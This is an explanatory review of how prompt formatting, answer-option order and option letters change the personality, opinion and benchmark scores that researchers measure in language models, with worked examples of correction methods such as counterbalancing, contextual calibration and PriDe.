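# How prompt format and answer order affect measured traits and values in language models

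## How does a model's answer become a claim about its character?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, and usually train it again to follow instructions and hold a conversation, to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In recent years, researchers have given these models tests that psychologists and pollsters designed for people. From the answers, they conclude that a model is agreeable, for example, or leans left politically, or prefers one outcome to another. Such conclusions have practical uses. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, relate them to a model's everyday usability, its tendency to make risky or harmful choices, and the growing number of studies that use models in place of human participants.

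A model's answers can shift, and sometimes reverse, when a researcher changes only the layout of the question, for example by using a different separator, adding a space, changing the letters that label the answer options or reordering the options. Such a *format change* leaves the meaning of the prompt (the text that goes into the model) intact.

### From a statement to a number

The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of statements for personality tests. Each statement or question in a test is called an *item*. Psychologists use the item "Am the life of the party" to measure extraversion, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, along with openness to experience, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. A person answers by ticking a box on a graded scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate", known as a *Likert scale*.

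A model can't tick a box on a questionnaire, so the researcher puts each item into a *template*, a fixed wording and layout used for every item. For example, the template in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (Song, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) presents the item as a statement about "you", lists five options lettered A to E, and ends with the words "Answer: I choose option". The model then continues the text.

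Software first splits this text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks, each with its own identifying number. Adding a space can change the token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives an example from the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1, where "D" is token 35 but "D" with a space in front of it is token 423. The model therefore receives different inputs for what a human reader sees as the same letter, which hints at how a change with no meaning can have an effect.

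The model computes a probability for every token that could follow the sequence of tokens it was given. Suppose that after the item about parties it gives 0.08 to A, 0.40 to B, 0.12 to C, 0.16 to D and 0.04 to E. The remaining 0.20 is spread over all other tokens, such as "I" or "Sure". B is the most likely option, so the researcher records B. If B stands for "moderately inaccurate", it scores 2 under the IPIP instructions, on a scale where "very inaccurate" scores 1 and "very accurate" scores 5. The researcher does the same for every extraversion item and averages the scores. If the average is low, the researcher claims that the model is introverted.

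For some extraversion items, such as "Don't talk a lot", agreement indicates less extraversion, so "very accurate" earns 1 and "very inaccurate" earns 5. Psychologists call these items *reverse-keyed*, and call items like the one about parties *forward-keyed*. The 50-item IPIP questionnaire has five of each for extraversion, and alternates between them to encourage people to pay attention to the content. Mixed keying also helps against *response bias*, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or with one label, regardless of the content. Somebody who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 on the forward-keyed items and 1 on the reverse-keyed ones, so they get a middling score instead of looking like an extreme extravert. Meyer and colleagues compare answers to the two kinds of item to separate trait from bias, and attribute most of the variation between models to bias.

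### Reading the answer

In the example above, the researcher looked at the probabilities for the first token of the reply and took the highest-ranking letter, without letting the model write anything. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this was reasonable for older models like GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their free text was often impossible to interpret.

The alternative to reading token probabilities is to let the model write its reply and then find the chosen option in the text. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple pattern search for the option's number. Researchers have little choice but to work from the text with many commercial models, because their makers do not release the full set of token probabilities.

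*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of reading a model's answer, the most likely first letter and the written reply. It tested six chat models from 2023 on 414 survey questions about public issues, with ten option orders for each question. The two readings differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Some of the mismatch came from refusals, where a model declined to give an opinion in its text but the letter probabilities still ranked one option highest. A reply may also open with "Sure", in which case the first token is not an answer. In five of the six models, the written answers also varied less across option orders than the first-token answers did, so some of the fragility in older studies probably comes from how they read the answers.

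Constrained generation is a compromise in which software blocks every continuation except the permitted options. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) used it in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* for models whose probabilities they could not obtain directly. It guarantees a usable number for each item, even if the model would otherwise have refused to answer, and the resulting score does not show whether it would have.

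### Questionnaires, surveys and forced choices

Opinion and value surveys use the same sort of multiple-choice prompt as personality questionnaires, but researchers often keep the probabilities of all the options instead of recording only the most likely one. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, a US pollster. They rescaled the probabilities of the substantive options to add up to one and treated the result as the model's distribution of opinions. In the invented example, this would give 0.10, 0.50, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05, with a mean of 2.6, whereas the most likely option alone gave 2. They then compared the model's distribution with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups, using a measure that treats neighbouring options as closer in opinion than options at opposite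 ends of the scale. A claim that a model's views resemble those of liberals, for instance, rests on this kind of comparison.

A *forced choice* uses no scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present two outcomes as options A and B, ask the model which it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as a reply. Their 500 outcomes range from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. From the replies to many such pairs, they estimate a number for each outcome, its utility, so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher utility.

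Mazeika and colleagues also present each pair in both orders and combine the answers. This is called *counterbalancing*, and it stops a tendency to answer "A" from favouring whichever outcome comes first. If a model answers "A" every time, it picks the parrot in one order and the property right in the other, so the combined result is an even split. Genuine indifference would also produce an even split, so researchers have to look at the two orders separately to tell the difference.

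### Reliability and validity

Psychologists check the reliability and validity of any such test before they trust its scores. *Reliability* is how consistent the results are when the test is repeated or when its items are compared with each other. *Validity* is how well the test measures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms is reliable but not valid, because it gives the same reading whatever a person weighs.

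Reliability in people is estimated by comparing many respondents, but it is less obvious what to compare when the respondent is a single model. Serapio-García and colleagues created variation by running each test 1,250 times with different short biographies and instructions around the items. Meyer and colleagues treated 56 models as the sample. Jung and colleagues doubted that anyone knows how to build a proper sample of language models, so they treated each model as one individual and counted how many of its answers stayed the same after a rewording, a new punctuation mark or a reversal of the options. All three procedures can produce a reliability figure, but the figures mean different things. A high figure from Serapio-García and colleagues' procedure does not guarantee that a model's answers would stay the same if the options were reversed.

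Validity needs evidence from outside the test. A score for extraversion should correlate with other tests of extraversion (convergent validity) and much less with tests of unrelated traits (discriminant validity). It should also relate to whatever extraversion relates to in people (criterion validity). Jung and colleagues apply a more demanding check by comparing scores with behaviour in ordinary tasks. For example, they gave models a questionnaire on sexism, then had the same models write reference letters for men and women. The questionnaire scores did not correlate with sexist language in the letters in the expected direction.

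### Why a trait claim needs invariance

A measurement is *invariant* if it gives a model the same score in every format that carries the same meaning. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for tests that work the same way across models, languages and settings, but failing to meet even the narrower definition is enough to cause problems.

The claim "this model is introverted" describes the model without mentioning the prompt format. Omitting the format is justified only if it has little or no effect on the score, because a trait is supposed to belong to the model, whereas the researcher chooses the format, perhaps arbitrarily. If changing only the format changes the score, the result shows at most that the model gives introverted answers in that format.

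Requiring identical scores across formats would be too strict, since human answers vary too. The size of the shift matters relative to the difference a researcher wants to interpret. If two models differ by 0.3 points and a new template moves each of them by a full point, we can learn very little from their ranking. This is rarely a concern with people. IPIP tells its users that the presentation format will have little effect on reliability and validity, and Song and colleagues cite human studies in which reversing the options left the results intact. Researchers who give a human questionnaire to models also adopt the assumption that format matters little.

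Format changes also affect factual tests, but an answer key limits the harm. One question in *Mind the Gap* is about the form in which silicon most commonly occurs in nature. If a model answers "oxide" in one layout and "sulfide" in another, the second answer is marked wrong, and the instability appears as lost accuracy. The key can also help researchers choose a format. *Mind the Gap* recommends one way of handling the space before the answer letter because models score better with it. Opinion questions have no correct answer, as Santurkar and colleagues note, and neither do personality items such as "Am the life of the party". When two layouts give different extraversion scores, the test provides no way to tell which one to discard.

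Suppose a model answers "B" to all ten forward-keyed items on an extraversion questionnaire, regardless of their content.

| Letter | Original order | Points | Reversed order | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very inaccurate | 1 | very accurate | 5 |
| **B** | **moderately inaccurate** | **2** | **moderately accurate** | **4** |
| C | neither | 3 | neither | 3 |
| D | moderately accurate | 4 | moderately inaccurate | 2 |
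| E | very accurate | 5 | very inaccurate | 1 |

With the options in their original order, the model answers "B", scores 2 and looks like an introvert. When the researcher reverses the options, the model still answers "B", but it now scores 4 and looks like an extravert. Repeating the test in either order gives the same score every time, so repetition alone would never expose the problem. Averaging the two scores gives 3, the middle of the scale, although the model never chose the middle answer.

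Mixed keying makes the failure harder to spot. With five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, the "always B" model scores 3 in both orders, so its average is invariant even though it has ignored every item. Invariant answers are not enough either. When Song and colleagues removed the letters from the options, four of their five models chose "very accurate" for every item, wherever that option stood in the list. Those answers pass the reversal test but carry no information about personality. Invariance is therefore necessary for a trait claim, but it is a fairly weak requirement.

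### What the claim is about

There is also some disagreement about what the trait would belong to if a measurement held up. At the lowest level, a language model predicts text by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, given the tokens so far. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, hold that at this level the model has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own.

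Mazeika and colleagues describe the model as closer to an agent with preferences. They argue that its choices are coherent enough to count as a value system that could guide its behavior.

Finally, one can describe the character the model presents to its users. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call this character the Assistant. They think it makes sense to talk about its traits and values, as one would with a person in a story, but they leave open whether the model also has some agency outside the Assistant.

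## How much do spacing, separators and the order of examples change answers?

Most measurements of format changes come from tasks with correct answers, where researchers can count the errors. The early ones used GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, with *few-shot prompting*. The user writes a few solved examples followed by an unsolved case in the same layout, and the model continues the pattern. A prompt for classifying film reviews might give "Subpar acting" with the label "Negative", "Beautiful film" with the label "Positive", and then a new review with no label.

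### The order of the examples

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 two labelled example reviews, a negative one followed by a positive one. The model labelled 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. When they swapped the two examples, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about the same as guessing. With four examples, changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

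*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, but no order was good in general. One order gave 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model but only 51.6% on the next size down. Order mattered less for larger models on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation in accuracy across orders was 10.7 points for the small GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest. When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, it was still 7.3 points for the largest model.

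Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. *Majority label bias* is a tendency to choose the label that occurs most often among the examples. *Recency bias* is a tendency to choose labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority label bias. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. *Common token bias* is a tendency to choose words that were frequent in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 equally common categories, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

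The personality template described earlier contains no solved examples, so majority label and recency bias do not apply to it directly. They could still arise if a researcher asks all the items in one conversation, because the prompt then includes earlier answers, much as it would include examples. Common token bias does not depend on examples, so the model may favor a word like "agree" over "disagree" before it receives any item.

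*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that in small current models, the internal components that process the examples still give more weight to later ones. Other components have the opposite effect, and with twelve examples the two roughly cancel, so reordering doesn't change the average result. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same examples and found that as examples were added, results varied less between orders on classification tasks but more on reasoning tasks.

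### Correcting for the bias

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction, *contextual calibration*. They replaced only the review in the prompt with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative, so an unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the two labels. In one prompt, GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive".

The correction divides each label's probability by the probability that the same label received for "N/A", then picks the label with the larger result. Suppose a real review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". Without the correction, the answer is "Positive". Dividing by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer becomes "Negative". The corrected answer is "Positive" only if the model gives that label more than 61.8%.

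Calibration with a blank input raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. When Lu and colleagues applied it to every order of their examples, accuracy rose but still varied a lot between orders. The choice of blank input also matters. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the blank and 79.4% with "the man." According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), later methods estimate the bias from random words in the task's own texts or from a batch of real inputs.

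Calibration treats any tendency to favor one answer on a blank input as an error. That is reasonable for film reviews when half of them are positive, but it is harder to justify for a personality test, because nobody knows how an agreeable model should answer a blank item.

### Spacing, separators and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, held the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout around them. To do this systematically, they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats. The basic unit is a field, such as "Passage: " followed by a text. It has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text. The rules can change:

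- the separator, for example to a dash, a double colon or a line break
- the spacing or punctuation that joins one field to the next
- the capitalisation of the descriptor
- the labels of listed options (A, a, 1 or I), the brackets around them and the space before them.

The words stay the same, and further rules exclude layouts that nobody would plausibly write. Sclar and colleagues call the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats the *spread*.

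Testing every format on every question would take 800,000 answers for 320 formats and 2,500 questions. The search method FormatSpread needs far fewer. It tallies right and wrong answers for each format to estimate the format's accuracy and the uncertainty of that estimate. At each step, it draws a plausible accuracy for every format from these estimates, then tests the format with the highest draw on another small batch of questions. Poor formats therefore drop out early, which leaves more tests for promising ones. The method uses half its tests to find the best format and half to find the worst. In the example above, it comes within two points of the true spread using 5% of the answers.

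The tests covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points and the largest, for Meta's Llama-2-13B, was 76. A search over 320 formats found a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 for the larger Llama-2-70B. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 and the maximum 56.2.

Some of the formats that produce such gaps are almost identical. In the examples below, {} stands for the text and \n for a line break.

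| Worse format | Accuracy | Better format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `input:: {} \n output:: {}` | 41.8% | `input::{} \n output::{}` | 61.6% |
| `Passage::{} Answer::{}` | 7.6% | `Passage:: {} Answer:: {}` | 63.8% |
| `COMMENT: {} ANSWER: {}` | 61.4% | `comment: {} answer: {}` | 71.4% |
| `Passage : {}. Answer : {}` | 37.2% | `PASSAGE : {}. ANSWER : {}` | 44.1% |

The first pair differs only in the space after each double colon, and removing that space raises the score by 20 points. In the second pair, which uses another task, adding the same space raises the score by 56 points. Capital letters lower the score in the third pair and raise it in the fourth.

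To see how typical these extreme cases are, Sclar and colleagues sampled 30 single changes per task, such as one new separator. When they scored the model's written reply by whether it began with the expected answer (*exact prefix matching*), 24% of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they took the valid answer with the highest probability (*probability ranking*), 11% did. So most single changes have little effect, but a researcher who picks one format can't easily tell whether it is an unlucky one.

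It is hard to know in advance which formatting features to avoid. Sclar and colleagues scored 500 formats on each of 31 tasks with Llama-2-7B and looked for features that separated good formats from bad ones. The choice of separator did so clearly in 22% of tasks, the style of option labels in 10%, and capitalisation and brackets in none. Knowing that one change helped also doesn't usefully predict whether the next will. In chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, accuracy rose twice or fell twice about a third of the time, as it would if the formats were in random order.

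The ranking of formats carries over poorly between models. If one format beat another on one model, it did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. The result of comparing models with a single template can therefore depend on the template. When one of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time.

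### How much of this comes from the scoring?

The gap between 24% and 11% suggests that part of the effect comes from how researchers read the answers. In a stereotype classification task from the same data, accuracy under probability ranking was 4.3% with a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without it. But under exact prefix matching, the format with the colon did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%.

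Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested four small open models and three commercial ones on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for an answer. They compared older scoring methods with a judge model. The older methods compared the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions, and used fixed rules to extract the answer from the text for open questions. The judge model received the question, the correct answer and the written reply, and checked whether the reply matched the correct answer in meaning.

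On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the older scoring. The standard deviation fell from 0.28 under that scoring to 0.005 with the judge. The templates also ranked the four open models more consistently with the judge, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark where the older software could already recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were stable under both methods.

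This is good evidence that some well-known spreads overstate how much a model's knowledge depends on the prompt. It also fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that written answers vary less than first-token probabilities. But on multiple-choice questions the comparison changes both how answers are scored and whether the model writes a reply, since the older method never lets it write one. The unstable probabilities are also real outputs of the model, and some opinion studies, including the one by Santurkar and colleagues, use such probabilities as their data.

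Individual answers can also change between templates even when the average score is stable. When human annotators checked the answers to a sample of questions under all 12 templates, 73% of the questions had the same verdict (right or wrong) every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% did.

The reply does not solve the main problem for personality and opinion items, which have no correct answer. A judge model can recognise that "I'd go with the second option" means B, which removes errors in reading. But if the tested model agrees with a statement in one template and disagrees in another, reading its answers more accurately does not remove the difference. Hua and colleagues also did not vary spacing or separators, so their results do not directly contradict those of Sclar and colleagues.

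*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) shows how far unreadable answers can distort a score. Mehta tested four open models on seven tasks with five wrappers, which are layouts that ask for the answer in a particular form. The average gap between a model's best and worst wrapper was 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2.4 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. When the prompt asked for JSON, a strict data format, with no extra markup, Phi-4 usually put a code marker in front. The software could read only 2.8% of these replies and counted the rest as wrong. Mehta also cut off replies after 24 tokens, which left little room for the wrapper that asked for reasoning before the answer, so some of the gap may come from the test itself.

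In a personality test, an unreadable reply is missing data rather than a wrong answer. If the researcher drops it, the score is based only on the items the model answered in the required format.

### Measuring sensitivity item by item

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong in one template, and the reverse in another, its accuracy is 50% both times and the spread is zero, even though both answers changed. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore compare templates question by question in *ProSA*. Their PromptSensiScore is the average difference in correctness between every pair of templates on the same question, averaged over all questions. In this example it would be 1, the maximum. They regard scores below 0.1 as robust.

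Zhuo and colleagues also found that models were more robust when they gave the correct answer a high probability. This makes sense, because a small shift in the probabilities is more likely to change the top answer when two options are close. A model with no strong lean on a personality item would give the options similar probabilities, so its answer would be more likely to change.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, offer an index that needs no correct answer and could therefore be applied to opinions. They write N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, with the same intent, and collect the model's response to each, y₁ to y_N. Then they check how much the probability of each response changes when another version replaces the prompt that produced it:

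$$d_{ij} = \frac{\left| \log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j}$$

Here L_j is the number of tokens in response y_j, and dividing by it keeps long responses from dominating the average. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.6 under its own prompt and 0.2 under another, d is about 1.1. POSIX averages d over every pairing of a response with another version of its prompt, then averages the results over all the prompts in a dataset.

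For Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions, new templates gave an index of 1.12, compared with 0.16 for paraphrases and 0.08 for spelling errors. A typical change of template thus altered the probability of an answer by a factor of about three. This is a problem for questionnaires, which mostly use multiple choice. In open-ended writing, paraphrases mattered more than templates. Training a model to follow instructions did not reliably lower the index.

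But POSIX can miss changes in which option a model chooses, because it compares strings of text. The "always B" model from the previous section would score close to zero even if the researcher reversed the options.

Chatterjee and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues both found that adding even one solved example usually made models less sensitive to the template. Personality tests that give no examples don't get this stabilising effect. Both studies changed the text around the examples, whereas the early GPT-3 results, which seem to conflict with this finding, came from changing the examples themselves.

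### Measurements from 2026

Recent models have improved, though unevenly. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open models on multiple-choice benchmarks. They grouped their changes by type and recorded the largest loss of accuracy within each group, averaged over six benchmarks. A selection of the results, in percentage points:

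| Model | Padding | Word-level changes | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 0.8 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.5 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 |

Padding adds extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt, so it is the closest to a pure format change. The two commercial models lose less than two points from it, while the small open ones lose far more. Word-level changes include extra spaces between words but also typos and split words, which make a question harder to read, so the losses they cause don't measure format sensitivity alone.

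Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones, but their padding results support a more favourable view of commercial models when only the format changes. Rankings are still a concern, since a single change of any type altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Letting Claude reason in writing before it answered only slightly reduced the average loss from the most harmful word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

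In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) found even less variation. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three sets of instructions: a plain question, a detailed expert role with a method to follow, and an order to reply with only one letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. GPT-5 used its full reasoning here but not in Brittlebench, which may explain part of the difference. The questions were also easy for these models, and scores near 100% have little room to vary.

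Scores still differ widely between prompts when the form of the answer matters. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compares six prompts on a set of mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B scored 34.8% with one and 51.4% with another, partly because models failed to put the answer in the box that the scoring software looked for. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) report that prompt format accounts for much of GPT-5.4's poor results on a set of legal tasks. They work for a company that sells a competing system, so their comparison needs some caution. They also found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100% within about a month, with the same prompt and model name. A researcher who compares two templates a few weeks apart could mistake such a model update for a format effect.

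For the best current models, an extra space or line break usually lowers scores on factual questions by a point or two, compared with the tens of points seen in 2021 and 2023. Assuming the same for personality and opinion items would be risky. The most stable results come from questions that the models answer correctly almost every time, and Zhuo and colleagues' work suggests that format should matter least for those questions.

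## Why does the position or letter of an answer option matter?

A language model may tend to pick an answer option because of its place in the list, which is called *position bias*, or because of its letter or number, which is called *label bias*. A personality template that always lists its options from A to E can't separate the two, because each letter always has the same position. For example, the question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 multiple-choice questions, when an even spread would give 12 or 13. D was also the last option, so a preference for the letter D and a preference for the last position would explain the count equally well.

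### Telling position from label

To separate the two biases, a researcher has to move the letters and the texts independently. The table shows four versions of a two-option question and the answers of two completely biased models.

| Version | First line | Second line | Model that always picks A | Model that always picks the first line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. agree | B. disagree | agree | agree |
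| Texts swapped | A. disagree | B. agree | disagree | disagree |
| Letters swapped | B. agree | A. disagree | disagree | agree |
| Whole lines swapped | B. disagree | A. agree | agree | disagree |

Swapping only the option texts changes both models' answers, which shows that each model has a bias but not whether it favors a position or a letter. The last two versions show which model has which bias.

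Early work moved the option texts but left the letters in place. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave five sets of questions to GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT. They used the correct answers to look for the orders that helped and hurt each model most. On logical deduction puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, 84.2% in the worst orders and 97.3% in the best. InstructGPT's scores ranged from 24.6% to 98.7%. These ranges show how many answers a change of order can change. A random shuffle would not produce such extremes, because it would help on some questions and hurt on others.

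Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to find out which bias was responsible. They tested 20 models on three benchmarks, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama-30B scored 68.2% on MMLU when the correct answer was always at A and 41.2% when it was always at D. GPT-3.5 did best with the answer at C (74.2%) and worst with it at D (60.9%).

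As a measure of bias, they took all the questions whose correct answer was A and computed the share that the model got right, then did the same for the other letters. The standard deviation of these shares is zero if the model does equally well whichever letter is correct. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU it was 5.5 points. They then made two changes:

- They shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter could now stand anywhere, which should even out a bias that comes from position. The measure hardly moved, from 5.5 to 5.1.
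- They removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option. The measure fell to 1.0.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias was real but irregular. Replacing the letters with numbers or lower-case letters did not help much. Neither did telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order or asking it to reason first.

The second experiment is less clean than the first because removing the letters also meant reading the answers differently. GPT-3.5 wrote out the whole option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the option texts. Some of the improvement could come from this change. The result also varied between models. Removing the letters lowered the measure by 6.4 points on average on MMLU, but raised it from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama-2-13B.

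Several studies from 2026 find that position matters more than the letter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the answer options of 400 legal questions without the questions, and placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. New labels mostly changed the strength of a model's preference rather than its direction, which suggests that labels are not the main cause. Claude Sonnet's preference for the last option, for example, ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 depending on the labels.

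*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trained models to answer consistently and then measured the bias that remained. On JudgeBench, where a model judges which of two responses is better, 79.0% of judgements were consistent when only the letters changed, but 45.5% were consistent when the order changed and each text kept its letter. On another judging benchmark, the two figures were close, at 62.8% and 66.9%. Since these models had been trained to reduce the bias, the figures do not show how strongly letters and order each affect models without this training.

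Letters may even limit position bias. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions and put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. This is only indirect evidence about tests, where models answer questions instead of writing them.

In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh L (2026) used a more direct test for both biases at once. They gave a model several options with identical descriptions and assigned the letters to positions at random, so the options differed only in position and letter. Their main subject was Laya, a small model that scores each option instead of writing an answer. With 12 identical options, the probability it gave to each position ranged from 4% to 18%. It also preferred some letters. A redesign that hid the order of the options from the model almost eliminated the position preference but not the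 letter preference, so in this model at least, the two biases have separate causes.

Which bias is larger depends on the model, the task and the way the researcher reads the answer. A questionnaire study therefore can't assume that new labels alone will solve the problem.

### Cancelling the bias

Counterbalancing can cancel both biases without separating them. Trying every order of four options takes 24 requests, and five options take 120. *Cyclic permutation* needs only as many requests as there are options. For each new request, the researcher moves every text up one place and the first text to the end, until each text has appeared beside each letter once, and then averages the probabilities that each text received. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on MMLU, this quadrupled the number of requests, lowered their measure of bias by 8.7 points on average and raised accuracy by 4.9.

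Rotating the options on a Likert scale breaks up the scale. One of the five orders would run from "neither" up to "very accurate" and then jump to "very inaccurate". Reversing the options keeps the scale intact, but "neither" stays in the middle beside the letter C, so reversal can't show whether a model chooses "neither" for its meaning or for its position or letter.

Zheng and colleagues also developed a cheaper method, PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two separate preferences, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the letters add up to one:

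$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{text beside that letter})$$

The *prior* is the model's preference for a letter regardless of which answer is beside it. It includes position bias, because each letter always has the same position in these prompts. The other factor is the model's preference for the content of the answer, which is what the researcher wants to measure.

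PriDe estimates the prior from a small sample of the questions, for instance 5%, which it asks in every cyclic order. Suppose one of them has two options and the model gives these probabilities:

| Order | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A = agree, B = disagree | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A = disagree, B = agree | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For each letter, PriDe averages the logarithms of the probabilities. With two orders, this means multiplying the two numbers in a column and taking the square root, which gives 0.632 for A and 0.316 for B. Each text appears beside each letter once, so the preference for content affects both columns equally and disappears when the two results are rescaled to add up to one. The prior is then 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B, a two-to-one preference for the letter A.

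Dividing the original probabilities by the prior recovers the preference for content. In the first order, "agree" gets 0.80 / 0.667 = 1.2 and "disagree" gets 0.20 / 0.333 = 0.6. In the second, "agree" gets 1.5 and "disagree" gets 0.75. Both orders now show a two-to-one preference for "agree", whereas the raw probabilities showed a four-to-one preference in the first order and a tie in the second.

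PriDe averages the priors of all the sampled questions, asks each remaining question only once, and divides the resulting option probabilities by this average. Suppose the average is also 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B, and a new question gets 0.60 for A ("agree") and 0.40 for B ("disagree"). Dividing gives 0.90 and 1.20, which rescale to 0.43 and 0.57, so the recorded answer changes from "agree" to "disagree". The arithmetic is the same as in contextual calibration, but the correction comes from real questions instead of a blank input.

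With four options, asking 5% of the questions four times and the rest once takes 1.15 times as many queries as a normal test. On ARC-Challenge, this lowered the measure of bias by an average of 5.6 points. Full cyclic permutation, which asks every question four times with the options rotated, lowered it by an average of 8.6 points.

PriDe's saving depends on the prior being similar across questions. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior from one subject worked reasonably well on others, but all of their questions had correct answers, so a prior estimated from them may not suit personality items. PriDe also needs the model's probabilities. In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) conclude that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for commercial models that return only text. This is practical for their own two-option questions, where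 it doubles the number of requests.

### How a model connects a letter to an answer

To answer with a letter, a model has to both choose an option and find the letter that belongs to it. Finding the letter is a separate skill called *symbol binding*. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% on MMLU when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts. It could pick out some correct answers but not give their letters. The version with 70 billion parameters scored 68% with letters.

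Models of this kind process a prompt in layers. In each layer, components called *attention heads* carry information between tokens, but a token can only receive information from earlier tokens. This restriction is called *causal attention*. In the line "A. agree", the letter comes before the text, so the model's internal state at "A" can't contain anything about "agree", and the model has to connect the two at a later token. Causal attention also makes the options unequal, because the model processes the first option without any information about the others but can use all the earlier options when it processes the last.

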